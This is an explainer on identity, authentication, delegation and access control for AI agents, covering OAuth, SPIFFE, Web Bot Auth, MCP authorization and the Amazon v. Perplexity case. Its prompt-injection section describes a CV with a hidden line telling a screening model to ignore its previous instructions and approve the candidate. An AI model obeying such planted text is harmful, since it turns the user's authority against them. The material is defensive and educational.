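# Identity, access control and model safeguards in AI products

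## What an AI product consists of, and the terms of access control

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which resources, and what they may do with them. Operating systems, databases and web services had it long before language models existed. It has become a distinct problem in AI products because many of them now contain agents. An agent is software in which a language model chooses the next actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions or services the agent can call, such as a mail server or a database. An agent that makes a mistake may delete a file or email a customer list to a stranger, whereas a reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer.

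Anyone who builds or buys such a product therefore has to know who is acting when an agent sends an email, what the agent may do for that person, and what can happen to data once the agent has read it. They also need to know how much of this a developer can leave to the model's training.

### The parts of an AI product

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into four components: a model, a harness, tools and an environment.

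The model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file or send a message. In Anthropic's example of an employee's travel expenses, a model without tools can read the receipt but cannot file it.

The harness is the application around the model. Anthropic uses the word for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it more broadly, as all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps state and produces effects outside itself. The broader definition is more useful for access control because it shows where a check can be placed. The model proposes an action in text, and ordinary software then performs or refuses it.

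*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that tools are often wrappers around existing programming interfaces, with a description attached so that a model can find and call them. Many products reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. The first design of MCP had no authentication, and its developers added it after feedback from users.

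The environment consists of the place where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach. The same agent can access different data on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone, and the stakes differ too.

An AI product also includes data stores and credentials. Data stores hold the records and documents that the agent reads, and often its own drafts and notes. Credentials are data that prove identity or authority, such as a password, a key or an access token. A mail server that receives a request with a valid credential usually has no access to the conversation that led to it, so any limits the user intended must reach the server in some other form or take effect before the request arrives.

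### One request, from start to finish

The following example is adapted from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research. A company that sells through partner firms has a report assistant. An employee asks it to summarise last quarter's approved sales records and mail the summary to Alice, the contact at one named partner.

The application first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's message and the descriptions of the available tools. The model then proposes a database query. The application runs the query, adds the returned records to the prompt and calls the model again. The model may now propose a calculation, a draft or another query. This loop of planning, acting and observing continues until the task is done or the agent needs a person's input.

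Four points along the way each need a permission of their own:

1. **Reading.** The assistant queries the sales database. It needs permission to read the approved records, which is a good deal less than permission to read the database.
2. **Sending data to a hosted service.** The assistant can process the records on the company's own machines or upload them to an outside analysis service. An upload discloses the records to another organisation. Where the model itself runs on an outside provider's servers, the prompt is already a disclosure of this kind.
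3. **Delegating review.** The assistant passes its draft to a second agent, which checks the figures. The reviewing agent has its own identity and its own credentials, so the assistant needs authority to share the draft with it.
4. **Mailing.** The summary leaves the company. Its content, its recipient and any approval that the company requires must all match what the employee allowed.

Permission at one of these points does not carry over to the next. An employee who is allowed to read a document might not be allowed to send it, and the same is true of her agent. Having a tool on its list also does not give an assistant permission to use it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish availability, which shows what an agent can call, from authorization, which governs what it is allowed to do.

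### The basic vocabulary

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a *principal* as the entity that receives authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability in a computer system. In the example, the employee, the report assistant, the reviewing agent and the hosted analysis service are all principals. The model is not, because the same model may serve the report assistant and a payroll agent at the same time, and those two should have different permissions.

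*Authentication* verifies that a principal is who or what it claims to be. The employee signs in with a password, and the assistant presents a key. *Authorization* determines whether a principal may perform a given operation on a given resource. A principal can be authenticated without being authorized. For example, the database may verify that the report assistant is calling and still deny the assistant access to the salary table.

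A *permission* is a rule that allows one kind of operation on one set of resources, for example reading approved sales records. The employee's authority is the whole range of what she may access and bring about. It may well include every sales record in her region and mail to any address in the world. A *grant* is the part of that authority which she hands to the agent for a task, with its conditions. Here the grant covers last quarter's approved records, one summary and one recipient. Company policy caps it, since she cannot hand over authority that she lacks. (For Saltzer and Schroeder "grant" was simply another word for "authorize"; writers on agents use it in this narrower sense.)

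An *approval* is a person's explicit confirmation of one sensitive action or of a wider grant. The assistant displays the finished summary with Alice's address, and the employee presses a button to send it. If the employee then wants to send a copy to Bob, a contact at another firm, the assistant needs another approval because the original grant doesn't cover him. Products often have a setting for which actions need approval. In some Anthropic products, users can mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so an agent may read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation.

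Credentials carry such decisions from one system to another, and OAuth is a widely used standard for this on the web. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines four roles. The *resource owner* can grant access to a resource (the employee). The *client* is the application that requests access on the owner's behalf (the report assistant). The *resource server* holds the resource (the sales database or the mail service). The *authorization server* issues access tokens (the company's sign-in service). An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, with a set of named permissions called its scope. With a token, the employee does not have to give the assistant her password.

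### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which recur throughout the work on agents.

*Least privilege* means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. The main reason is to limit damage. If the report assistant can read only approved records, neither a bug nor a deception can make it leak unapproved ones. Least privilege also helps investigators after an incident, because they have fewer programs to examine when fewer had the relevant permission.

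*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every protected resource. This is hard to achieve because the check has to cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because that result is wrong if the principal's authority has since changed. For the report assistant, complete mediation covers the first call to each tool, the reviewing agent's requests and any second attempt to send the mail.

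The principles are intended as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one may still be acceptable, but someone should look closely at why it does.

### Why agents strain these ideas

Least privilege assumes that someone can specify in advance what access a job requires. In a conventional program, the developer writes the sequence of calls into the code, so an administrator can work out the necessary permissions from it. An agent selects its calls as it works. The report assistant, for example, may find that some records are in euros and others in dollars, and search for a table of exchange rates that nobody had mentioned. Permissions that allow for no such unexpected needs make the agent much less useful, but granting enough access to cover all of them abandons least privilege.

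Which permissions are necessary also depends on the plan. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to produce the same report. A local plan runs on the company's own machines and uses only the approved records, while a hosted plan retrieves more data and uploads it to an outside firm for analysis. The hosted plan may need every one of its permissions, even though the local plan produces the same report and discloses less. An administrator who sees only the hosted plan will wrongly conclude that the task needs all those permissions.

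The employee's request does not settle the matter either. "Send Alice the numbers," for example, does not specify which numbers. In an ordinary application, clicking a button is a clear and auditable sign of what the user wants. But agents take free text, scanned invoices and forwarded email threads, and South points out that they must extract both the task and the limits of their authority from these.

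How to limit an AI agent's access is not settled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. Combining data can also make it more sensitive. For example, a summary of a hundred harmless records can be a trade secret. They asked how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether a given user may see the result.

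Another difficulty is that the system prompt, the employee's request, the sales records and the text of any document the assistant opens all reach the model as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data in that stream. The model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from everything that came before.

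Attackers can use this through *prompt injection*, a term dating from 2022 for text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. The text is often hidden in content an agent reads. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. This is an *indirect* prompt injection, because the candidate has no access to the system and only wrote something it would later process. The term "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent guarantee, and David C thinks it quite possible that they never will.

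The danger for the report assistant might be a request, in a retrieved document, to copy the summary to Bob. The assistant also reads the company directory to find Alice's address. Both texts bear on the task, and neither has any authority to widen the grant. The directory supplies evidence for a choice that the grant already permits, whereas the request would add a new recipient, but nothing in the text stream marks that difference for the model. An indirect injection can have effects ranging from theft of the user's data to unintended actions with the user's credentials (Microsoft, 2025), because a successful attacker can use whatever authority the agent holds.

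Problems can also arise while a task is running. The assistant might queue its mail at noon and send it at two, even though the employee withdrew her approval at one. It might lose access to the database but keep a cached copy of the records. The reviewing agent might continue working after the assistant has changed its plan. If the mail service fails to acknowledge a message, the assistant cannot tell whether a second attempt would deliver the summary twice. Zhou and Zhang argue that checking the first call does not help in any of these cases, and that the system has to track delegated work, derived data and pending operations until the task is over. Access tokens can also expire before a long task ends, so the product must renew them without extending the original grant.

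### Model safeguards and product controls

A developer who wants the report assistant to email only Alice has two options. She can tell the assistant in the system prompt not to email anyone else, or she can give the mail tool a list of permitted recipients that contains only Alice's address, so that the software rejects every other address.

The sentence in the system prompt works only as far as training has made the model follow it. It relies on a *model safeguard*, which is trained behaviour, or a classifier on inputs or outputs, that restricts what a model will do. The recipient list is a *product control*, a restriction that software outside the model enforces, whatever the model outputs. A classifier may also be a separate program, and the application can use its result to stop a message. But that result is an estimate with some rate of error, so classifiers are grouped with the model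 safeguards.

The large developers make nearly the same distinction in other words. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic from deterministic mitigations. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates defences in the model, which shape what an agent tends to do, from limits on its environment, which determine what it can reach. On its developers' blog, Google calls system prompts "soft constraints" and gives the example of a refund agent told "Never refund more than the order total". That instruction may fail under prompt injection or work differently after a model update, so the hard limit has to be enforced outside the model. The companies' agreement carries some weight because they all sell models and have little to gain from understating what a model's own safeguards can do.

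Product controls are limited too, because they enforce only what their rules express. A recipient list blocks an email to Bob but not an email to Alice that contains unapproved figures. It is hard to write a rule that detects whether a paragraph gives away a customer's name, but a model will often notice. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) therefore argues for combining deterministic controls with defences that rely on a model's reasoning. In the report assistant, a model could check the text of the summary while the mail tool enforces the recipient list. If the model missed something, the summary would still reach only Alice.

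## Identifying and authenticating an agent

Suppose the sales database's log contains the line "report-assistant read 412 records". The name "report-assistant" could refer to five different things, and each is useful for answering a different question.

| Identity of | In the example | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The version of the language model that proposed the query | Whether a known flaw in the model could have affected the result |
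| The software | The report assistant as its developer built it | Which program to repair or block |
| The instance | The single run that one employee started at 9:14 | Which grant applies |
| The operator | The company that runs the assistant | Who answers for it, and whom to call |
| The user | The employee who asked for the summary | Whose authority the assistant is using |

An agent's software, operator, model, user and task can change separately. For example, a company can switch its assistant to another provider's model and still run it for the same staff. An access control system therefore usually identifies the agent by its software and operator, which stay the same for months, and attaches the user and task to each request. The model is best treated as a property of the software, like the version of a library it uses.

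### Identification, authentication and attestation

Identification means naming a principal. A program that writes "report-assistant" at the top of its request has identified itself, truthfully or not. Authentication tests the claim, usually by requiring the program to use a secret key that only the real report assistant should hold. South points out that when an agent acts for a person, the service must authenticate both the software and the user, and establish that the user meant to delegate something to the software.

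Attestation is evidence about what code is running. In its strict form, a chip in the computer calculates a fingerprint of the program as it loads, and changing even one character of the program changes the fingerprint. The verifier sends a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint. The verifier then compares the fingerprint with that of the version it has approved. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.

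A key alone does not show which program is using it. A thief who copies the report assistant's key can authenticate as the report assistant from any program. Attestation shows which code and files were loaded, but it cannot show what an agent's model will do with a document it receives later.

### Three hard cases

Two employees start the report assistant at the same moment, one with access to European sales records and the other with access to Asian sales records. Both runs use the same model, code and key. If the database authenticates only the software, it cannot distinguish the runs, so an administrator has to give the report assistant access to both regions, and either run can then read the other's records. To separate them, the system could give each instance its own identity or issue a token for each task that names both the user and the agent. The token is often more practical because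 an instance may last less than a minute, and nobody can write a policy for an identity that does not exist yet.

In the second case, the developer rewrites the system prompt, or the model provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name. The key is still valid, so the assistant authenticates as before. This is correct for accountability, since the same company is still responsible for the assistant. But whoever approved the assistant did so after testing a version that is no longer in use. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about relying on the result of an earlier check applies here to the agent itself.

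Attestation would reveal the new system prompt if the fingerprint covered the file that contains it, but it would reveal a new model on the provider's servers only if the provider supplied its own evidence. It seems better to keep the agent's name and record the versions of the prompt and model as attributes, so that the mail service can refuse an untested version. If any change created a new agent with a new identity, correcting a spelling mistake would cancel every permission, and administrators would probably learn to renew permissions without checking them. Practice isn't settled. Booth and colleagues asked the public which metadata an agent's identity needs, whether it should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries.

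The third case is an agent that works inside its user's browser. When a person signs in to a website, the site gives her browser a session cookie, a credential that the browser returns with every later request. An agent in that browser uses the same cookie. As the blog Educated Guesswork explains, the agent acts as the user through the same links, buttons and form fields, so the site does not have to add special support for it or agree to its presence. The site has authenticated only the user, and the agent has no identity there. An employee might want her agent to compare prices on a supplier's site and never place an order, but the supplier cannot enforce that limit because the agent's requests look like her own. South adds that such agents bypass the authorization controls companies have built into their programming interfaces.

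### Workload identity inside an organisation

The first two cases arise mostly inside a company, which controls both the agent and the database. In these cases, companies often use workload identity, where a workload is any running piece of software. It addresses a problem with credentials: a program needs one to prove its identity, but if a developer stores it in the program's files, anyone who can read those files can steal it.

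SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open specifications for naming workloads and issuing cryptographic credentials to them. SPIRE is software that implements it. For the report assistant, it would work as follows:

1. An administrator registers a name for the assistant, made up of the company's domain and a path such as "sales/report-assistant". She also lists the properties by which SPIRE can recognise it, for example the service account it runs under and the container image (the packaged program) it was started from.
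2. A SPIRE helper program on each machine proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. The report assistant starts and asks the helper for its identity over a channel that exists only on that machine. It presents no password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and compares that process's properties with the administrator's list.
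5. If they match, the assistant receives a private key and a certificate bearing its name. The certificate typically expires within hours, and SPIRE renews it automatically.
6. When the assistant connects to the database, each side presents its certificate and checks the other's.

A stolen certificate soon becomes useless, and the developer has no long-lived secret to protect. SPIRE's documentation calls steps 2 and 4 attestation, though step 4 usually relies on what the operating system reports about a process rather than a chip's measurement of the process's code.

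The name distinguishes agents only by the properties on the administrator's list. If one process serves twenty employees, all twenty runs share a certificate, so solving the case of the two regions requires another token. If the assistant downloads its system prompt after it starts, changing the prompt does not change the certificate. Booth and colleagues are suitably cautious in describing SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify and authenticate agent workloads.

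### Client ID Metadata Documents

Workload identity depends on an administrator registering the program beforehand. With MCP, however, a user may connect an AI application to a server whose developer has never heard of that application. OAuth still requires the authorization server to have some identifier for the client.

MCP earlier used Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client registers itself with the server and immediately receives credentials. South calls this a critical security flaw because open registration creates many anonymous clients. Anyone can register a program under the name "Report Assistant", and the server cannot check the name.

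A Client ID Metadata Document replaces the registration with a web page. MCP's specification of November 2025 recommends this method where the client and server have no earlier relationship. It has five steps:

1. The developer publishes a short file at a secure web address on her own domain. It gives the application's name and the addresses to which a server may return the result of a sign-in. It can also contain a public key.
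2. When a user connects the application to a new service, the application sends her to the authorization server and gives the file's web address as its client identifier.
3. The authorization server downloads the file. It checks that the identifier written in the file matches the address it came from, and that the return address in the request is on the file's list.
4. The server shows the user the application's name and domain, and she approves or declines.
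5. If she approves, the server sends a one-time code to the return address, and the application exchanges the code for an access token.

The server now has good evidence that whoever controls the domain published this description of the application, but much weaker evidence that the program making the request is that application. Every copy of a desktop program gives the same web address as its identifier. The return address is often on the user's computer, so malware there can claim a well-known program's identifier and wait for the code. The user would see the familiar name on the approval page.

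A public key in the file helps when the application runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can keep the matching private key there and use it to sign requests for tokens. The signature authenticates the application as a whole but does not distinguish one agent instance from another. Putting the private key in every desktop copy would achieve little, since any user could extract it.

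### Signed requests to websites

An ordinary website can't tell from either method that its visitor is an agent. Browsers and bots send websites a line of text, the user-agent string, which names the software. But any program can send any string, so the string identifies the software without authenticating it.

Web Bot Auth is a proposal for adding the missing proof:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a directory on its own domain.
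2. For each request, the operator's software signs the name of the website it is contacting, along with the time of signing and an expiry time. It attaches the signature and the location of the directory.
3. The website, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and verifies the signature and the times.
4. The website applies its own policy. It may admit the agent, slow it down, charge for access or refuse.

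The signature covers the website's name, so a site that receives a request cannot pass it off as a request to another site. The expiry time limits how long anyone can replay the request.

The method applies an existing standard for signing web requests, published in 2024 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF set up a working group on Web Bot Auth in 2025. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* described the method as newly proposed and reported that ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's browsing agent, was already signing its requests. In Cloudflare's test, a ChatGPT crawler stopped when a site's published rules for bots disallowed it. Cloudflare has an interest in the protocol because it sells bot filtering and helped design it, but the report shows that at least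 one large operator was using signatures on live traffic.

A valid signature proves that the operator's key signed the request, but not which user sent it or that the agent will behave well, and it doesn't entitle the agent to access. An operator that runs its agents on its own servers can guard the key there. An agent in a browser on the user's laptop has the same difficulty guarding a key as the desktop program above, unless the operator's servers sign each request or issue a temporary key. An agent that doesn't sign its requests may pass for a person.

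### Whether agents need identifiers of their own

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began with standards that companies already use. Besides MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, its concept paper by Booth and colleagues lists OpenID Connect, which adds sign-in to OAuth; SCIM, which automates creating and removing accounts; and Next Generation Access Control, a standard for writing policies based on the attributes of users and resources. NIST asked how these standards might need to change for agents.

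The main argument for this approach, made by South, is that an agent calling an outside service is a client application, and engineers have years of experience in securing those. If each vendor invented its own identity system for agents, developers would have to build a new integration for each one, and each system would have its own weaknesses. South wrote the white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains one of the standards in question, but still acknowledges their limits. According to the paper, OAuth works well within one organisation while the user is present, but may fall short when agents cross organisational boundaries, work unattended for long periods or serve several people at once.

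*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, with information that outsiders dealing with the system can look up. An instance could be as small as a single chat session. Without IDs, a user may be unable to verify that a system has a safety certificate, an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and nobody may know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. The paper compares AI systems with aircraft, where an identifier refers to one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other aircraft of that type. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where a system could have a large effect on the world, for instance by making payments or contacting real people.

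Suppose a fault makes the report assistant send Alice the same summary four thousand times. The company can use the run's certificate and token to trace it, but Alice's firm cannot read those and has only the sender's address. With an ID, the firm could find out that the sender is an automated system, which run is at fault and whom to call to stop it.

The two approaches disagree less than their starting points suggest, since a certificate or a signed web request could carry the kind of ID that Chan and colleagues describe. Existing standards do not supply an agreed list of facts about an agent, someone to vouch for those facts, or a reason for operators to provide them. These are mostly institutional problems that new cryptography would not solve.

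NIST's project won't settle the matter soon, because its first phase covers only agents inside enterprises. Booth and colleagues exclude external agents from untrusted sources, where separate IDs would help most, though they may address public-facing agents later. They took comments on their concept paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk by a co-author of the concept paper, reports more than 600 formal responses and describes a planned project to demonstrate how to identify, authenticate and authorize agents. According to the concept paper, the project would eventually produce a practice guide, with example systems that NIST's cybersecurity centre builds in its laboratories from commercial technology.

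### The privacy objection

The operators with the most to hide will not use voluntary IDs. IDs therefore protect a website only if it treats unidentified agents worse, or if the law requires all agents to identify themselves. Either measure would affect the people who use agents as well as the companies that make them.

An identifier that stays the same from site to site lets sites combine their records. A health forum and an insurer, for example, could work out that the same person's agent had visited both. Tracking cookies already make some of this possible, but people can delete them, which they could not do with an identifier required by law. A site that recognises agents can also charge their users more or turn them away. The strongest objection comes from Perplexity AI, which makes an AI search engine and a browser. In a November 2025 blog post, reproduced in Sneos' *Intelligent reply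 to Perplexity cofounder blog post* (2025), the company argues that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" and that companies have no right to discriminate between users by the AI they choose.

How strong the objection is depends on what the identifier refers to. If an operator signs all its users' requests with one key, the signature identifies the product but not the person behind a request. But someone who runs her own agent from her own domain is the only person behind her key, so her signature comes close to identifying her by name. If each instance has its own ID, changing that ID with every task makes it harder to link across sites, although the operator can still connect the tasks.

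A visitor can also prove something about herself without giving her name. In Privacy Pass, a protocol that the IETF published in 2024, an issuer can sign tokens without being able to recognise them later. The user presents a token to a website, which can verify the signature but cannot learn from the token whom the issuer gave it to. An agent could use such a token to show that a reputable operator is responsible for it. This anonymity weakens accountability, since Alice's firm could not use the token to find the person who should stop the four thousand emails.

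South reaches the opposite conclusion from Perplexity about the open web. If sites cannot tell which agents to trust, they may lock everyone out of pages that are now public, and South sees robust authentication as the way to prevent that. Both outcomes seem possible. An authentication requirement limited to payments or messages to strangers, in line with Chan and colleagues' priorities, would expose much less than one covering every page an agent reads.

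### When the user permits an agent and the website forbids it

When a user has signed in to a site, the site can identify her, and an undeclared agent conceals only the tool she is using. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is about such a case. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize such products in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

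Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against computer hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damages.

Amazon argues that an application that buys from other businesses for its customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares such applications to food delivery apps, which order from restaurants. In its October 2025 letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) also raised security concerns. It wrote that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for protecting them, and that hiding the agent kept Amazon from managing the risk.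 Amazon also complained that Comet gave customers a worse service because it did not offer the option of adding a product to an existing delivery.

Perplexity replies that the assistant belongs to the user and acts with her credentials, permissions and rights. It argues that Amazon's real concern is advertising, since AI agents "don't have eyeballs", a phrase quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Amazon also had a competing shopping agent, "Buy for Me", which it had demonstrated in April 2025, as Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* noted.

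An earlier case supported Amazon's position. In 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled in a dispute between Facebook and Power Ventures. The court held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords, and that continuing to access the platform after a written demand to stop is unauthorized. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before Amazon's suit.

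On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the outcome of the case. It barred Comet's agent from Amazon's site and required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained. MediaPost's *Court Temporarily Lifts Order Banning Perplexity From Amazon* reports that she found strong evidence that Comet entered with the users' consent but without Amazon's authorization. She thus treated the two permissions as separate and the user's as insufficient. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit had suspended the order before it took effect.

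In the appeal, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla also supported Perplexity. News/Media Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting Amazon.

On 4 August a three-judge panel cancelled the injunction. Its reasoning, which the law firm WSGR sets out in detail, depended on which computer contacts which. Comet runs on the user's machine, and only the browser requests pages from Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. The panel found that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, and concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. It rejected Amazon's argument that servers which direct the shopping are hardly passive.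 The panel also decided that the assistant itself could not be the one gaining access, because the statute applies to persons and the judges considered the assistant a tool.

The panel also relied on the rule that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. It feared that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access.

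The judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" in the hacking statutes and to the facts before them, and left other claims open, so it does not establish that a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but warns that Perplexity may face other legal problems. In a comment on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman points to a footnote in which the court says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. He also expects courts to examine what each provider's software does, with no clear point at which the provider becomes the one acting. A provider that runs an agent on its own servers could therefore count as the one acting, unlike Perplexity with Comet, even if both agents have the same permission and instructions from the user.

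On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. People who used Muse to shop received a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them. The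 block shows that a site can sometimes detect an agent that has not declared itself, though a site that has to guess will presumably also block some human customers.

At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one of Amazon's claims, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge had dismissed some claims in the amended complaint and allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. If the Ninth Circuit's reasoning governs those claims, much will depend on whether the user's device or Perplexity's servers contact Amazon when the assistant runs on an iPhone or iPad.

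## Delegation: acting for a user with limited authority

Perplexity's assistant uses the customer's own Amazon session, so its requests have her full authority and identify only her. A company that runs agents for its staff usually wants an agent to have only part of the employee's authority, and wants the agent's requests to show that an agent is using it.

### Impersonation and delegation

In *impersonation*, the service receives only the user's identity. The employee gives the report assistant her password, or the assistant presents a token that names only her, and the sales database lets it do everything she can do. In *delegation*, the assistant keeps its own identity, and the token names both her and the assistant.

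Many access tokens are short signed records with named fields. The field "sub", for subject, holds the person whose authority is in use. The field "act", for actor, holds the party that is using it. A delegated token for the report assistant might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "employee-208",
  "act": { "sub": "report-assistant" },
  "aud": "sales-database",
  "scope": "approved-records:read"
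}
```

The "aud" field holds the audience, the one service that should accept the token. Without the "act" line, this would be an impersonation token. The database's log would show that the employee read 412 records, and an investigator could not tell whether she or the assistant had read them. The database could not apply a stricter rule to the assistant, such as a daily cap on records, and an administrator could not block the assistant there without also blocking the employee.

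The "act" field comes from OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard the IETF published in 2020. Ordinary OAuth tokens often include the client's identifier, so the service can also see which application obtained the token. The advantage of "act" is that it can contain another "act", so one token can record a chain of agents. Impersonation is still used partly because many older services recognise only user accounts and have nowhere to record a second identity.

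### A proposal for authenticated delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose an extension of OAuth and OpenID Connect. It would let a service verify that its visitor is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person gave it the permissions it is using. The proposal has three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the one that an identity provider already issues when she signs in.
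- The agent-ID token describes the agent. It may hold only an identifier, or also the agent's capabilities and known limitations.
- The delegation token is new, and the user signs it. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by a hash (a short fingerprint) of each, and it contains the permissions and an expiry time.

The employee signs in with the identity provider, registers the report assistant there and signs the delegation token. The assistant then presents the tokens to the sales database, which checks the signatures, confirms that the references match and applies the limits. A different agent could not use the delegation token with its own agent-ID token, because the reference would not match.

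A description of an agent's capabilities can matter as much as the agent's permissions. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent signs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can only read text, but the patient file it receives includes a specialist's video assessment. Its diagnosis leaves out the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the portal had received a description of the agent's limits, it could have requested that a person review the video.

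Deciding how to write the permissions is harder. South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which limits what an agent may do ("draft a financial report"), from resource scoping, which limits the files, databases and tools it may use. They recommend resource scoping as the foundation because ordinary software can enforce it exactly. Plain language is easier for users, but a phrase like "sensitive data" is too vague to enforce. The paper therefore suggests that the user describe the limits in a sentence, a language model translate it into formal rules, and the user review the rules before they take effect.

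This translation is the weakest part of the proposal. A user may miss an error in a long list of rules, and a prompt injection could produce rules that allow more than she intended. The paper leaves testing such translations to future work, so it doesn't show how often they would be wrong. It also acknowledges that users would have to sign in repeatedly for different services, and that the identity provider could track which services a person's agents visit.

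The proposal also has a legal purpose. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be responsible for her representative's actions if an outsider could reasonably assume she had authorized them, even if she had not. How courts will apply this to AI agents is uncertain, but a verifiable token would at least let the outsider check the agent's authority instead of relying on appearances.

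### From a refused request to an authorized call

MCP uses OAuth almost as it stands, without a separate delegation token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, sets out the sequence. Suppose the sales database is behind a remote MCP server that the report assistant has never contacted:

1. The assistant sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with the status code 401 and typically indicates where to find a metadata file and which scope the request needs.
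2. The assistant downloads the file, which lists the authorization servers that the MCP server trusts. It chooses one and downloads that server's description of itself.
3. The assistant chooses the client identifier that it will use with the authorization server.
4. The assistant generates a random secret, the verifier, and calculates a hash of it, the challenge. It records which authorization server it is about to use. It then opens that server's sign-in page in the employee's browser and sends along the challenge, the scope and a "resource" parameter with the MCP server's address.
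5. The employee signs in and approves. The authorization server returns a one-time code through the browser, preferably with its own identifier in a field named "iss", for issuer.
6. The assistant compares that identifier with the one it recorded.
7. The assistant sends the code, the verifier and the resource parameter to the authorization server, and receives an access token.
8. The assistant repeats its original request with the token. The MCP server checks the token and its audience, and returns the records.

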